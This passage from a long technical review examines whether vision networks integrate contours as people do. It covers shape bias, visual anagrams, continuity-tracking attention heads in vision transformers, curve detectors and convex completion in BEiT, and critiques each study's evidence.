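so bias and average accuracy correlate positively whenever networks differ more in their accuracy on segments than on dots. It is a real finding that they do, since better networks could have improved equally on both. But it is weaker than the claim that integration drives performance.

In a sample of 50 networks, the bias also correlated at 0.671 with accuracy on photographs degraded by noise, blur and the like. Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as a sign that contour integration makes networks more robust. However, the bias correlated at 0.67 with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which mostly show whole objects, so the simplest explanation is that good networks are better at all of these tasks.

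In people, the advantage of segments over dots hardly changed with the number of elements. This is weak evidence against the idea that the advantage comes from joining neighbouring segments, because the gaps are much wider at 12% than at 100% and should be harder to bridge. But closely spaced dots also suggest a direction, which would shrink the advantage in the dense drawings, so the two effects may cancel out.

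### Shape bias and texture bias

A network has a shape bias if it tends to classify an image by the object's shape when shape and texture disagree, and a texture bias if it tends to go by the texture. The standard test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018, uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. If a network gives the shape's category for nₛ images and the texture's category for nₜ, then

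shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Geirhos's group found that people mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture.

Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small convolutional networks (ResNet-18) on ImageNet and about 1.2 million fragmented versions of its photographs. These networks got better at naming fragmented objects and slightly worse at naming ordinary photographs. They also developed a higher shape bias than a network that Geirhos's group had trained specifically to have one, using photographs with randomly replaced textures. The Geirhos network's integration bias was barely half that of humans. Training on complete contours had little effect on either bias, so removing texture from the training images does not alone explain the improvement.

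Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration leads to shape bias. But training on dots alone also raised the shape bias above that of Geirhos's network, so the effect does not depend on learning to join oriented segments. Every fragmented training image also carried its object's label, so the training teaches a network which arrangements of fragments go with "boot" as directly as it teaches how edges continue.

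Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network gives shape or texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe their measure as accuracy on these images. If that accuracy counts only shape answers, this objection doesn't apply to their result.

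A network can also give the shape answer without using the whole outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but leaves large parts intact. It kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well, while people kept 76%. The network depended mainly on local shape, such as a handle or a heel, as the local-cue account would predict. More modern training raised its result on the 6-by-6 grid from 28% to 62%.

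### Visual anagrams

An experimenter can test for sensitivity to the overall arrangement by keeping the parts the same and changing only their positions. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) did this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches. Each set forms one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant.

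The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both images correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer for both images, so it could get at most one right. With nine categories, random guessing gives a score of 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

Scores varied widely among 86 trained networks, even among those with similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on category labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%, although it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet (75.0% against 76.4%). The best networks approached human scores. Rearranging the patches creates new edges where they meet, and a network might have used those as local cues. BagNets, which can only use small regions of an image, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that local cues were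 not enough to score well.

Doshi and colleagues tested three training methods that raise shape bias, including the texture replacement used by Geirhos's group, and found that they barely changed the score. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found in 2024 that networks trained for shape bias were no better at naming fragmented objects. A high shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network combines distant parts of an outline.

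The researchers also tested where the combining takes place by restricting attention, one layer at a time, in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. The score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers, when each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when each patch could receive information only from more distant ones. A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that high-scoring networks also preserve the layout of the patches into their deeper layers, while the content of each patch comes to reflect its surroundings.

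A network's good performance on anagrams is strong evidence against the local-cue account of that network, but no evidence against shape templates, because a network with stored templates for a wolf and an elephant would classify both images correctly. The images also have no gaps, so recognizing them doesn't require contour completion.

### Familiar objects and stored shapes

The fragmented drawings have the same weakness. Lonnqvist and colleagues chose objects that people recognise easily. In a pilot experiment, 46 people named pictures of objects in their own words, and the researchers kept only categories on which at least 90% agreed. They also made sure that no network had trained on the drawings, which were still unpublished. But the networks may have trained on many thousands of other pictures of the same kinds of object, such as boots.

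The advantage of segments over dots shows that people and networks use orientation, but not how they use it. A stored template of a boot's outline specifies the direction of the edge at each point as well as its position. A segment can match or mismatch the template in both direction and position, while a dot can do so only in position, so segments make it easier to tell a boot from a hat. Networks with more training data would also have more and better templates. Shape templates therefore predict the segment advantage and its growth with training data, as geometric regularities do.

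A version of the experiment with unfamiliar shapes could distinguish them. An experimenter could generate random smooth closed outlines, matched to the objects in size and curvature. On each trial, a person would see one whole outline, then two fragmented ones, and choose the fragmented one with the same shape. For a network, the experimenter would check which fragmented outline produced activations closer to those for the whole one. The whole outline would again have a different size and position, so that shared pixels could not explain a match.

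If a network with a bias of 12 points on everyday objects had nearly the same bias on these outlines, stored objects could not explain it. If the bias fell to 1 or 2 points, most of it would have come from familiarity. To avoid the problem with low accuracies, the test should use numbers of elements that make accuracy on dots equal for both kinds of shape. People should take the test too, since familiarity may also explain part of their advantage.

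Another set of drawings could keep every segment in place but turn it across the contour, like the rungs of a ladder. A system that has learned to interpret these segments could still tell the contour's direction, but good continuation would no longer link them. Doshi and colleagues have shown that a network can learn to detect unfamiliar paths, though only after training on such paths. It is still unknown whether networks without that training use the same ability to recognise objects.

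The team has since become more cautious. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May, covers the same comparison and concludes that object recognition is possible without contour integration. The team describes human-like integration in networks as limited to coarse scales and seemingly independent of how well a network recognises objects overall. They now ask whether recognising contours and recognising objects might be separate processes, in people as well. This view is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's title, but it fits the evidence better. Their statement that all the networks performed far below people on fragmented images also seems inconsistent with the earlier results for GPT-4o, which was not one of the 1,038 models.

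### Vision-language models in 2026

GPT-4o is no longer exceptional at recognizing fragmented objects. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned photographs of animals into sparse black-and-white fragments of contour and asked 11 vision-language models to describe them. The best model, GLM-5V-Turbo, named 88% of the animals, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 82% and GPT-5.5 at 73%. Seven people averaged 71%, but this figure is rough because each judged only about five of these images. Six models did better on the fragments than on the original photographs, perhaps because the fragments isolate the animal's shape.

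The same animals were much harder to recognize when Pu and colleagues drew them as grids of typed characters, with denser characters for darker areas. People still named 69%, but GPT-4o named 47%, GPT-5.5 only 1%, and GLM-5V-Turbo none. All these models evidently had the animals' shapes stored, so recognition must also depend on extracting an outline that the model can match to a stored shape. The models may have failed because they processed the characters as text, which would be a problem with reading the display, not with completing a shape.

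The newest models may still fail in these ways. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that strong perception is now common among leading models and that GPT-6 Astra has reached human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. But Pu and colleagues found no steady improvement from one release to the next on their tasks, and GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-4o on both kinds of animal drawing.

Nor does human-level accuracy mean that a model recognises shapes as people do. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on solid silhouettes of familiar objects and compared their mistakes with those of ten people. They used a measure called error consistency,

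κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong about an image. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, chance alone makes them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other.

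Silhouettes have no gaps, so this result is about recognising shapes, not completing them. It still suggests a useful addition to the fragment study, where Lonnqvist and colleagues compared only accuracies. They avoided error consistency because it can require hundreds of trials per condition, and they had 48 objects at each density. With more objects, researchers could test whether GPT-4o and people fail on the same drawings.

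### Building geometry into the network

Instead of waiting for a network to learn how edges continue, one can put the rule in by hand. Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, start from a mathematical model of the visual cortex. It describes an edge by its position (*x*, *y*) and its direction θ, and a completed border as a path that can only move in the direction it currently points:

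dx/dt = u cos θ,  dy/dt = u sin θ,  dθ/dt = v

Here *u* is the speed and *v* the rate of turning. A bicycle obeys a similar constraint, since it can roll and steer but not slide sideways. The model connects two edges by the shortest path, counting both movement and turning towards its length. The resulting curves resemble the association field that Field, Hayes and Hess proposed.

BorderNet is much simpler than this theory. It is LeNet5, a small, old convolutional network, with four fixed filters in front. Each filter is a 7-by-7-pixel square of zeros with a three-pixel-wide bar of ones running horizontally, vertically or along a diagonal. Coutinho and colleagues trained LeNet5 and BorderNet on whole images of handwritten digits or clothing, then tested them on images covered with black diagonal stripes or grids. They repeated each experiment 100 times, and the table lists some of the average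 accuracies, with LeNet5 first and BorderNet second. MNIST and EMNIST are sets of handwritten digits.

| Cover (width of bars, space between them, in pixels) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (2, 4) | 93.9% → 96.0% | 82.2% → 77.4% | 96.2% → 97.6% |
| Stripes (3, 3) | 78.8% → 83.9% | 68.9% → 68.3% | 84.3% → 89.1% |
| Stripes (6, 4) | 35.4% → 31.3% | 35.4% → 38.5% | 32.2% → 47.7% |
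| Grid (1, 1) | 88.2% → 85.9% | 72.2% → 71.7% | 93.9% → 89.0% |
| Grid (3, 3) | 38.4% → 41.2% | 38.1% → 43.3% | 39.8% → 41.3% |

Coutinho and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent except under severe occlusion. BorderNet did better than LeNet5 with many covers, especially on digits, but it did worse on clothing behind narrow stripes and on all three datasets behind the finest grid, where LeNet5 still recognised most images.

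The gains may come from blurring rather than from completing borders. Because the filters contain only ones and zeros, each adds up the brightness along a bar. If a black stripe three pixels wide cuts straight across a white stroke, a filter lying along the stroke and centred on the gap still covers four white pixels for every three black ones, so it gives 4/7 of its full response and bridges the gap. But the image passes through all four filters in sequence, which together blur it in every direction. A single round blur of similar width would be a simple control. If it helped as much, the gains would not depend on the filters' orientation.

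Even if the filters do complete borders, the task doesn't require it. Ordinary LeNet5, which has no built-in rule for continuing edges, recognised 79% of the MNIST digits when stripes hid half of each image. There are only ten possible answers, and both networks had trained on thousands of whole examples of each, so they could score well by matching the visible pieces to stored digits. A fairer test of the built-in geometry would use characters from an alphabet the network had never trained on, and measure whether the filters make a striped character's activations more similar to those of the same character without stripes.

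## Attention heads that follow a continuous edge

BorderNet continues edges because its designers built in filters that do this, but an ordinary vision transformer has no such filters. A mug that covers thirty patches enters the network as thirty separate lists of numbers, and nothing in those lists marks them as parts of the same object. To treat them as one object, the network has to compute which patches belong together and store the result in its activations.

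Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for such a marker. They trained a probe to tell from the activations for pairs of photograph patches whether both patches belonged to the same object.

### A probe for pairs of patches

A linear probe is badly suited to determining whether two patches belong to the same object. It gives each patch a score *u*, adds the two scores to a constant *b*, and classifies the pair as "same object" when the total is above zero. For two patches from object A to be classified correctly, 2u(A) + b must be above zero, and for two patches from object B, 2u(B) + b must be above zero. The average of these totals, u(A) + u(B) + b, is then also above zero. This average is the total for one patch from each object, so the probe wrongly classifies that pair as "same object".

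Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the activations of the two patches together:

p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here *x* and *y* are the lists of activations for the two patches in one layer. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights that reduce each list to a much shorter one. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry, then adds up the products and the learned constant *b*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Since the order of the patches should not matter, the researchers made W₂ a copy of W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped. In those rows, similar entries count against a match.

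In an invented example with no flipped signs, the short lists are (2, 1) for *x* and (1, 2) for *y*. The products of their matching entries add up to 4. If *b* is −2, the total is 2 and the probability is 88%. If a patch with the short list (−1, 1) replaces *y*, the total is −3 and the probability is 5%.

On photographs, the probe reached 90.2% accuracy for DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It reached 84.2% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and only 76.3% for a masked autoencoder (MAE). The quadratic probe also did better than one that assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories, so the networks encode more than whether both patches show the same kind of object, such as a car.

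These results don't show how the networks group the patches. Patches of one object usually lie close together and have similar colours and textures. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that a probe can score well by linking nearby patches, because random pairs from the same object are mostly near each other. To find out whether a network uses the edges, an experimenter has to make the other cues less useful.

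### Two identical blobs

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, used drawings of two identical blobs. A program made each blob by placing points at random distances around a centre, joining them into a smooth closed curve and filling it with a single colour. It then put an exact copy 5 to 12 pixels away. The blobs have the same colour, texture and shape, so a network cannot use those cues to tell them apart. Proximity is also less reliable, because patches that face each other across the narrow gap belong to different blobs. A second set of images contained two identical open curves, drawn as lines 6 pixels thick.

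The researchers tested seven transformers, each with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. For every layer, they trained a quadratic probe on whole shapes and tested it on new whole shapes and two kinds of scrambled shapes. In the first kind, they rotated each patch that contained part of a shape by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the second, they kept the patches upright but shuffled them among the positions the shape occupied. Both changes keep the contents of the patches but break the outline.

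The table gives the accuracy in the best layer. For scrambled shapes, it gives the higher of the two results. The number after each name is the patch width in pixels. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.1%.

| Network | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs | Whole curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, 16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2, 14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
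| MAE, 16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet labels, 16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet labels, 32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, 32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Every network was more accurate on whole shapes than on scrambled ones, by an average of about 10 percentage points for blobs and 13 for curves. But accuracy on scrambled shapes stayed far above the 50.1% baseline. For blobs, averaged over the networks, more than three quarters of the advantage over that baseline remained after scrambling. Continuity is therefore one cue among several, and proximity probably accounts for much of the rest, since most nearby patches still belong to the same blob. Scrambling reduced accuracy more for curves, perhaps because blobs also have interior patches of uniform colour, which look the same after a rotation.

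Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar image features rather than broken continuity. The probes were trained only on whole shapes, and scrambling produces jagged borders and sudden jumps in colour that were absent from their training data. These could change the activations in ways that make a probe less accurate even if the information about grouping is still there. Training a probe on scrambled shapes would show how much of the loss remains.

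The masked autoencoder did best on whole blobs, although Li and colleagues had found a larger version barely better than the baseline on photographs. The two experiments differ in their images and in what the probes trained on, so the contrast could have several causes. One possibility is that a blob's outline is enough to separate it from its twin, while grouping a dog's nose with its tail takes some knowledge of dogs. If so, a network trained to predict hidden patches learns how edges run more readily than which parts make up an object.

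### The continuity index

Tartaglini and Lepori next looked for the attention heads that detect continuity. They used images of a single blob, chose one patch on its boundary as the target, and slid the target out of line in small steps. At displacement *t* = 0, the target's piece of edge meets the edges in the neighbouring patches, and the fit gets worse as the target moves further. At each step, they recorded the largest attention weight from a neighbouring boundary patch to the target and averaged this over all the boundary patches in the image.

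A head might respond to something in the target itself, such as its colours, so they repeated the measurement with the target rotated by 90 or 270 degrees. The continuity index is the ratio of the two measurements, with a minimum of 1:

S(t) = max(1, A(t) / A_rotated(t))

In an invented example, the attention at *t* = 0 is 0.24 for the upright target and 0.03 for the rotated one, so S is 8. With the target 8 pixels out of line, the values are 0.06 and 0.03, and S falls to 2. Further out, they are 0.02 and 0.04, a ratio of 0.5, so S takes its minimum value of 1.

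The index measures a head's relative preference, not the size of its attention weights. A head with weights of 0.008 and 0.001 also scores 8, though it moves very little information between the patches. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that switching off the head will have a large effect.

A head could also score high at *t* = 0 without responding to alignment. Rotating the target by 90 degrees changes the tilt of its edge, so a head that links patches with similarly tilted edges would score well even if the edges did not meet. Sliding the target tests this because it moves the edge without changing its tilt. In the heads with the highest scores, the index peaked at *t* = 0 and fell steadily as the target moved away. A preference for similar tilts would not produce that pattern. This check resembles the sideways shift that Doshi and colleagues applied to contours in AlexNet.

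The heads might still be doing something simpler than good continuation, such as comparing only the colours on either side of the border between patches. A head that did this would pass both tests, because when a patch is rotated or moved out of line, its edge no longer meets the neighbour's edge at the border. But it would also link two lines that meet at a sharp corner, which good continuation should not favour. An image in which the edges meet at the border but turn sharply there would distinguish the two explanations.

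Heads with high scores lie mostly in the first four layers. In the networks trained on ImageNet labels, they are mainly in layers 1 and 2 (numbering from 0), and in DINO most are in layer 2. In DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder, they continue through layers 4 and 5. Probe accuracy tends to rise or peak at about the same depth, as expected if these heads help group the patches. In two untrained networks, the index was 1 in every layer except the first, where attention still depends directly on the pixels, so the high scores in later layers must come from training.

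### The same heads on other shapes

The researchers repeated the measurement with open curves and with objects in ImageNet photographs. For each network, they correlated the scores of all 144 heads between pairs of image sets. The average correlation was 0.664, so heads that followed the edge of a blob tended to follow the edge of a real object too. A few heads with very high scores may account for much of this, since this type of correlation weights extreme values heavily. For the photographs, they measured the index only at *t* = 0, because sliding a patch would have created unnatural breaks with the background, so the photograph results do not rule out a preference for similar tilts.

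Whole-shape templates are an unlikely explanation for the results with random blobs, as with the random paths in the contour displays, because the program draws a new outline each time. Even if the network had stored an outline, it could not use it to tell which of two identical copies a patch belongs to unless it also tracked where each copy was. The same continuity heads also respond to closed blobs, open curves and photographed objects, which is further evidence against templates because these have no overall shape in common.

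As with the random paths, the head could still be using templates for short pieces of edge. But a head that applies such templates anywhere and to any object is in effect following a geometric regularity.

These results also count against the local-cue account, at least for these heads. Attention changes when the target turns or moves, even though the patch attending to it stays the same. A preference for one kind of target, such as vertical edges, would not explain this, because the researchers averaged over the whole boundary, where rotation turns about as many edges towards the vertical as away from it.

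### Switching off the continuity heads

To test whether the heads contribute to grouping, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced their outputs with average values. Researchers have also ablated heads in BEiT and in masked autoencoders. For each probe, Tartaglini and Lepori ablated the five heads with the highest index in the layers before it, and measured how much accuracy it lost on whole and on scrambled shapes. They defined

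selectivity = loss on whole shapes − loss on scrambled shapes

If accuracy falls from 96% to 88% on whole shapes and from 85% to 82% on scrambled ones, the losses are 8 and 3 points, and the selectivity is the difference, 5 points. A head that contributes only by following continuous outlines should affect accuracy only on whole shapes, because scrambled shapes have no such outlines.

In each network, the ablation reduced accuracy on whole shapes more than on scrambled ones at one or more layers. General damage could produce a small difference of this kind, since accuracy on whole shapes starts higher. The researchers therefore also ablated 20 random sets of heads at each layer, each with the same number of heads from each earlier layer as the continuity set. They report that ablating the continuity heads typically had a more selective effect than ablating the random ones, "at least for 1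 layer per model".

This standard is easy to meet, because the researchers compared the continuity heads with only the middle half of the random sets' results. Five randomly chosen heads would score above that range a quarter of the time. If the results at 12 layers were independent, the chance of this happening at one or more layers would be 1 − 0.75¹², or about 97%. The results are not independent, because the ablated sets overlap from layer to layer, but success at a single layer is still weak evidence.

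The test might also understate the heads' importance. Many of the networks have far more than five heads that follow edges, so the remaining ones could take over, and some of the random sets probably included continuity heads. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". Ablating more heads and fixing in advance the layer at which to measure the effect would make the test more convincing.

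Even a clear result would show only what a probe can read from the activations, which may differ from what the network uses. Li and colleagues came closer to testing use by taking the part of DINOv2's activations that their probe relied on and shuffling it among the patches of an image. For a system trained to mark out individual objects from the activations, the score for overlap with the true regions then fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINOv2's own training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The network therefore seems to rely on this part of its activations, though some of the damage may come from disturbing them at all. In two middle layers, the probe's scores also correlated with attention weights, but only at 0.16 and 0.20. A strong correlation would have been surprising because attention has many other functions.

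### Curve detectors

An attention head can match edges between patches only if the activations describe the edge inside each patch. Researchers found units that describe edges this way in convolutional networks well before anyone looked for them in transformers.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in InceptionV1. Each responds most to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away from it, and together the ten cover nearly all orientations. They respond to curves of many sizes, and colour and brightness have little effect. A simple drawing of a curve can raise a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles produce a weaker response, which grows as the corner becomes rounder.

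These neurons are in layer 3b. In the next layer, 4a, the researchers found curve detectors that seemed specific to particular objects. In photographs, one responded to the rims of cups and pans viewed at an angle, although it had first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves. From one layer to the next, the network therefore goes from describing edges regardless of the object to something closer to a template. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between the two is a matter of judgement.

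In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out from a vision network's weights how it builds curve detectors out of detectors for lines and edges. To test this account, they set the weights of a new network by hand, using the same principles. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original network's did, across a range of sizes and orientations.

The ten neurons left some gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, filled several of them with a sparse autoencoder, a method that describes a layer's activations as the sum of a few features from a large learned set. A feature can be spread over many neurons, so examining neurons one at a time may miss it.

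The more recent *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) suggests that counting detectors is the wrong approach. It uses features that can vary in several dimensions, not only in strength, and a single one covered every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, the feature's activity traced a closed loop. Three regular waves, repeating once, twice and three times per turn, made up 89% of the activity's variation. The separate neurons and Gorton's features each respond to a section of this loop. InceptionV1 thus has one continuous code for the direction a curve faces, which is hard to describe as a collection of stored shapes.

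*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports similar features in transformers. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three networks and labelled 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, they found curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together cover all angles. They also traced how the network builds a detector for the upper half of a round shape. Contrast features in the first layer feed a line detector in the second, which feeds a curve detector in the third and then the upper-half detector in the fourth. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order.

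These features mostly describe what lies inside a single patch. To measure their preferred angles, the researchers drew a complete curve within every patch. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners but does not respond when the border between patches cuts through the corner. The method also averages each feature over all patches and bypasses the attention heads, so it cannot show how an edge continues from one patch to the next. The continuity heads could connect edges across patches, but nobody has yet shown that they take these curve features as input.

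### Touching patches and gaps

The whole outline is visible in all of Tartaglini and Lepori's images. The patches that a continuity head links touch, and the edge crosses the border between them without a break. At most, the head is grouping by good continuation. It rejoins an edge that the transformer split when it divided the image into patches, whereas contour completion has to bridge a stretch of outline that is missing from the image.

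Links between neighbouring patches could still add up to a long contour. If a head connects the first patch to the second and the second to the third, later layers can pass information along the chain. But one blank patch breaks the chain, because it contains no edge for its neighbours to match. To continue the contour past it, the network needs a link between patches that do not touch.

Singal's measurements suggest that such links are weaker. Using a similar probe, Singal found that the probability of assigning two patches of one object to the same object falls with the distance *d* between them, roughly as

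P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 patches on one set of photographs, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The constant *c*, about 0.43, represents grouping at any distance, and Singal found that it is associated with the object's category. Distant patches may therefore be grouped because both look like parts of a dog, for example, which is closer to template matching than to following an edge.

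Singal also found that objects partly hidden behind others were grouped as well as fully visible ones of the same size. This would be stronger evidence of amodal completion if it included only pairs of patches on opposite sides of a cover. A cover often hides only one end of an object and leaves the rest in one piece. In that case, most pairs of patches still have an unbroken stretch of the object between them.

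In one photograph of overlapping deer, Li and colleagues' probe correctly linked separated parts of the same animal. Category alone cannot explain this, since all the animals are deer, but colour, distance or posture might. DINOv2 uses links between more distant patches to recognise the visual anagrams, but Doshi and colleagues did not test whether those links follow edges.

The continuity index could be adapted to test whether a head joins edges across gaps. An experimenter could paint over one boundary patch with the background colour, then shift the patch on one side of the gap out of line and measure the attention it receives from the patch on the other side. Such a head should still attend most strongly when the two visible pieces lie on one smooth curve. Covering the middle patch with a grey square instead of erasing it would test amodal completion.

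## Why transformers favour convex regions: probes and component attribution

A network may follow an edge from patch to patch without representing which of the two regions beside it is the object. Psychologists call the object the figure and the other region the ground. People see the edge as the outline of the figure, and the ground seems to continue behind the figure. Amodal completion depends on which region the edge seems to belong to. In the barred disc, people see the edges of the bar as belonging to the bar, so the black pieces can continue behind it. If those edges belonged to the black pieces, the pieces would be complete as they are.

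Convexity is one of the cues that people use to decide which side of a contour belongs to an object. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc or a triangle. The convex hull of a shape is the smallest convex region that contains it, and its outline is the one a rubber band would take if stretched around the shape. For example, a triangle 12 centimetres wide and 12 high becomes a dart if a triangular notch, as wide as the base and 4 centimetres deep, is cut out of its base. The dart's hull is the original triangle, which has an area of 72 square centimetres. The notch takes up 24 of these, so the dart fills two thirds of its hull.

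### Convexity in people and in photographs

People tend to see convex regions as figures, but how strongly depends on the display. Peterson and Campbell (2023), in *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, describe earlier work in which people saw a display for a tenth of a second. They chose convex regions as figures only slightly more often than chance when the display had two regions, but 85 to 90% of the time when it had eight alternating convex and concave regions and the concave ones were all the same colour. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues (2026) showed strips of several regions to ten people, who saw 92% of the enclosed regions, 87% of the convex ones and 66.5% of the symmetric ones as figures. The result for symmetric regions was not significantly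 above chance.

Convexity is also a geometric regularity of natural scenes. Fowlkes, Martin and Malik (*Local figure-ground cues are valid for natural images*, 2007) asked people to mark which side of each contour was the figure in 200 photographs. They then compared the two sides within a window around points on the contour, measuring a region's convexity as the share of pairs of points in it whose connecting line stays inside the region. Figures tended to be more convex, smaller and lower in the picture than their surroundings.

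The relation is weak, however. In windows with a radius of 5% of the contour's length, convexity provided 0.018 bits of information about which side was the figure, about as much as a yes-or-no cue that is right 58% of the time. Convexity also added little once size was known, because a region that is smaller within the window tends to be convex there. *Natural-scene statistics predict how the figure-ground cue of convexity affects human depth* (Burge, Fowlkes and Banks, 2010) reports that the step in depth at a border also tends to be larger when the nearer surface has a convex silhouette. People use this regularity and see more depth at such borders.

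Experiments on convexity may not all test the same property. Tanrıkulu and Singh (2024), in *Everyone knows what convexity is*, compared several measures of convexity with published human judgements. Some versions of the point-pair measure gave a higher score to the side that people usually consider less convex. Scoring each region by the share of its convex hull that it fills matched people's choice of side, but did not predict how strong their preference was.

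### Filling in a dart

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, tested whether a masked-image model called BEiT completes shapes convexly. They generated 10,000 images of black darts on a white background, with random positions, orientations, sizes and angles. In each image they hid the patches that cover the notch. If S is the dart and H(S) its convex hull, the notch is

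N = H(S) \ S

which means the part of the hull that lies outside the dart. BEiT could fill the hidden patches with black, which turns the dart into a triangle, or with white, which restores the notch.

BEiT suits the test because its predictions come from a fixed vocabulary. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used a separate network to translate each image into a 14-by-14 grid of visual tokens, chosen from a codebook of 8,192. A token is roughly a code for what a patch looks like, and a decoder can turn a grid of tokens back into a picture. During training, the researchers hid about 40% of the patches in each photograph, in blocks, and BEiT learned to predict their tokens. For each hidden patch, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in the codebook and converts the scores into probabilities. BEiT therefore has to divide its probability between distinct tokens, whereas a network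 that predicts pixels could average the possibilities and fill the notch with grey.

BEiT reliably favoured the triangle, even though no visible fragment points along the triangle's base. Any visible part of the notch's two inner sides points towards the notch's tip, so good continuation would favour restoring the notch.

The mask determines how much evidence of the notch was available to BEiT. The dart's two inner sides form the border of the notch, so a mask that covers every patch touching the notch hides both sides completely. The visible part would then fit a triangle about as well as a dart, and completing it as a triangle would not contradict any visible edge.

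### Attribution to layers and heads

To find out which components produce the preference, Arnold and Gröbner used logit attribution, a method that researchers developed for language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each patch, called the residual stream. Every attention head adds its output to this list, and so do the perceptron layers, which process each patch separately. BEiT calculates its final scores from the resulting sum, so one can work out how much each component adds directly to the score of any token. For a component with output **o**,

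attribution = (**o**ᵀW)[figure] − (**o**ᵀW)[ground]

W is the table of weights that converts the final list into scores. "Figure" stands for the tokens of a black, filled-in notch, and "ground" for the tokens of a white, open one. A positive value favours the triangle.

Suppose the list has only two numbers. The score for a black token is the first number plus twice the second, and the score for a white token is twice the first minus the second. A head that outputs (2, 1) adds 4 to black and 3 to white, so its attribution is 1. A head that outputs (1, −1) subtracts 1 from black and adds 3 to white, so its attribution is −4. The attributions add up to −3, so together the two heads favour the notch.

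In BEiT, the median attribution of the residual stream stayed near zero through the early and middle layers. It moved clearly towards the triangle only in the last layer, where attributions also varied much more from dart to dart. In the first layer, only head 9 stood out, favouring the triangle weakly but consistently (layers and heads are numbered from 0). Heads in later layers had stronger effects in both directions. Head 6 of layer 9 favoured the notch, for example, but the heads that favoured the triangle outweighed it. Arnold and Gröbner conclude that head 9 of layer 0 provides a "seed" of convexity and that the later layers resolve the competition between triangle and notch.

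The attributions alone are weak support for this account because they include only what a component adds directly to the final scores. They miss any influence head 9 has on what later heads compute. They can also overstate a component's effect, because later components can erase what it wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this in a four-layer language model.

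The values near zero in the middle layers are ambiguous too. W was fitted to the output of the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that W cannot decode. The sudden change at the end could therefore be partly a change in the format of that information.

### Scaling one head

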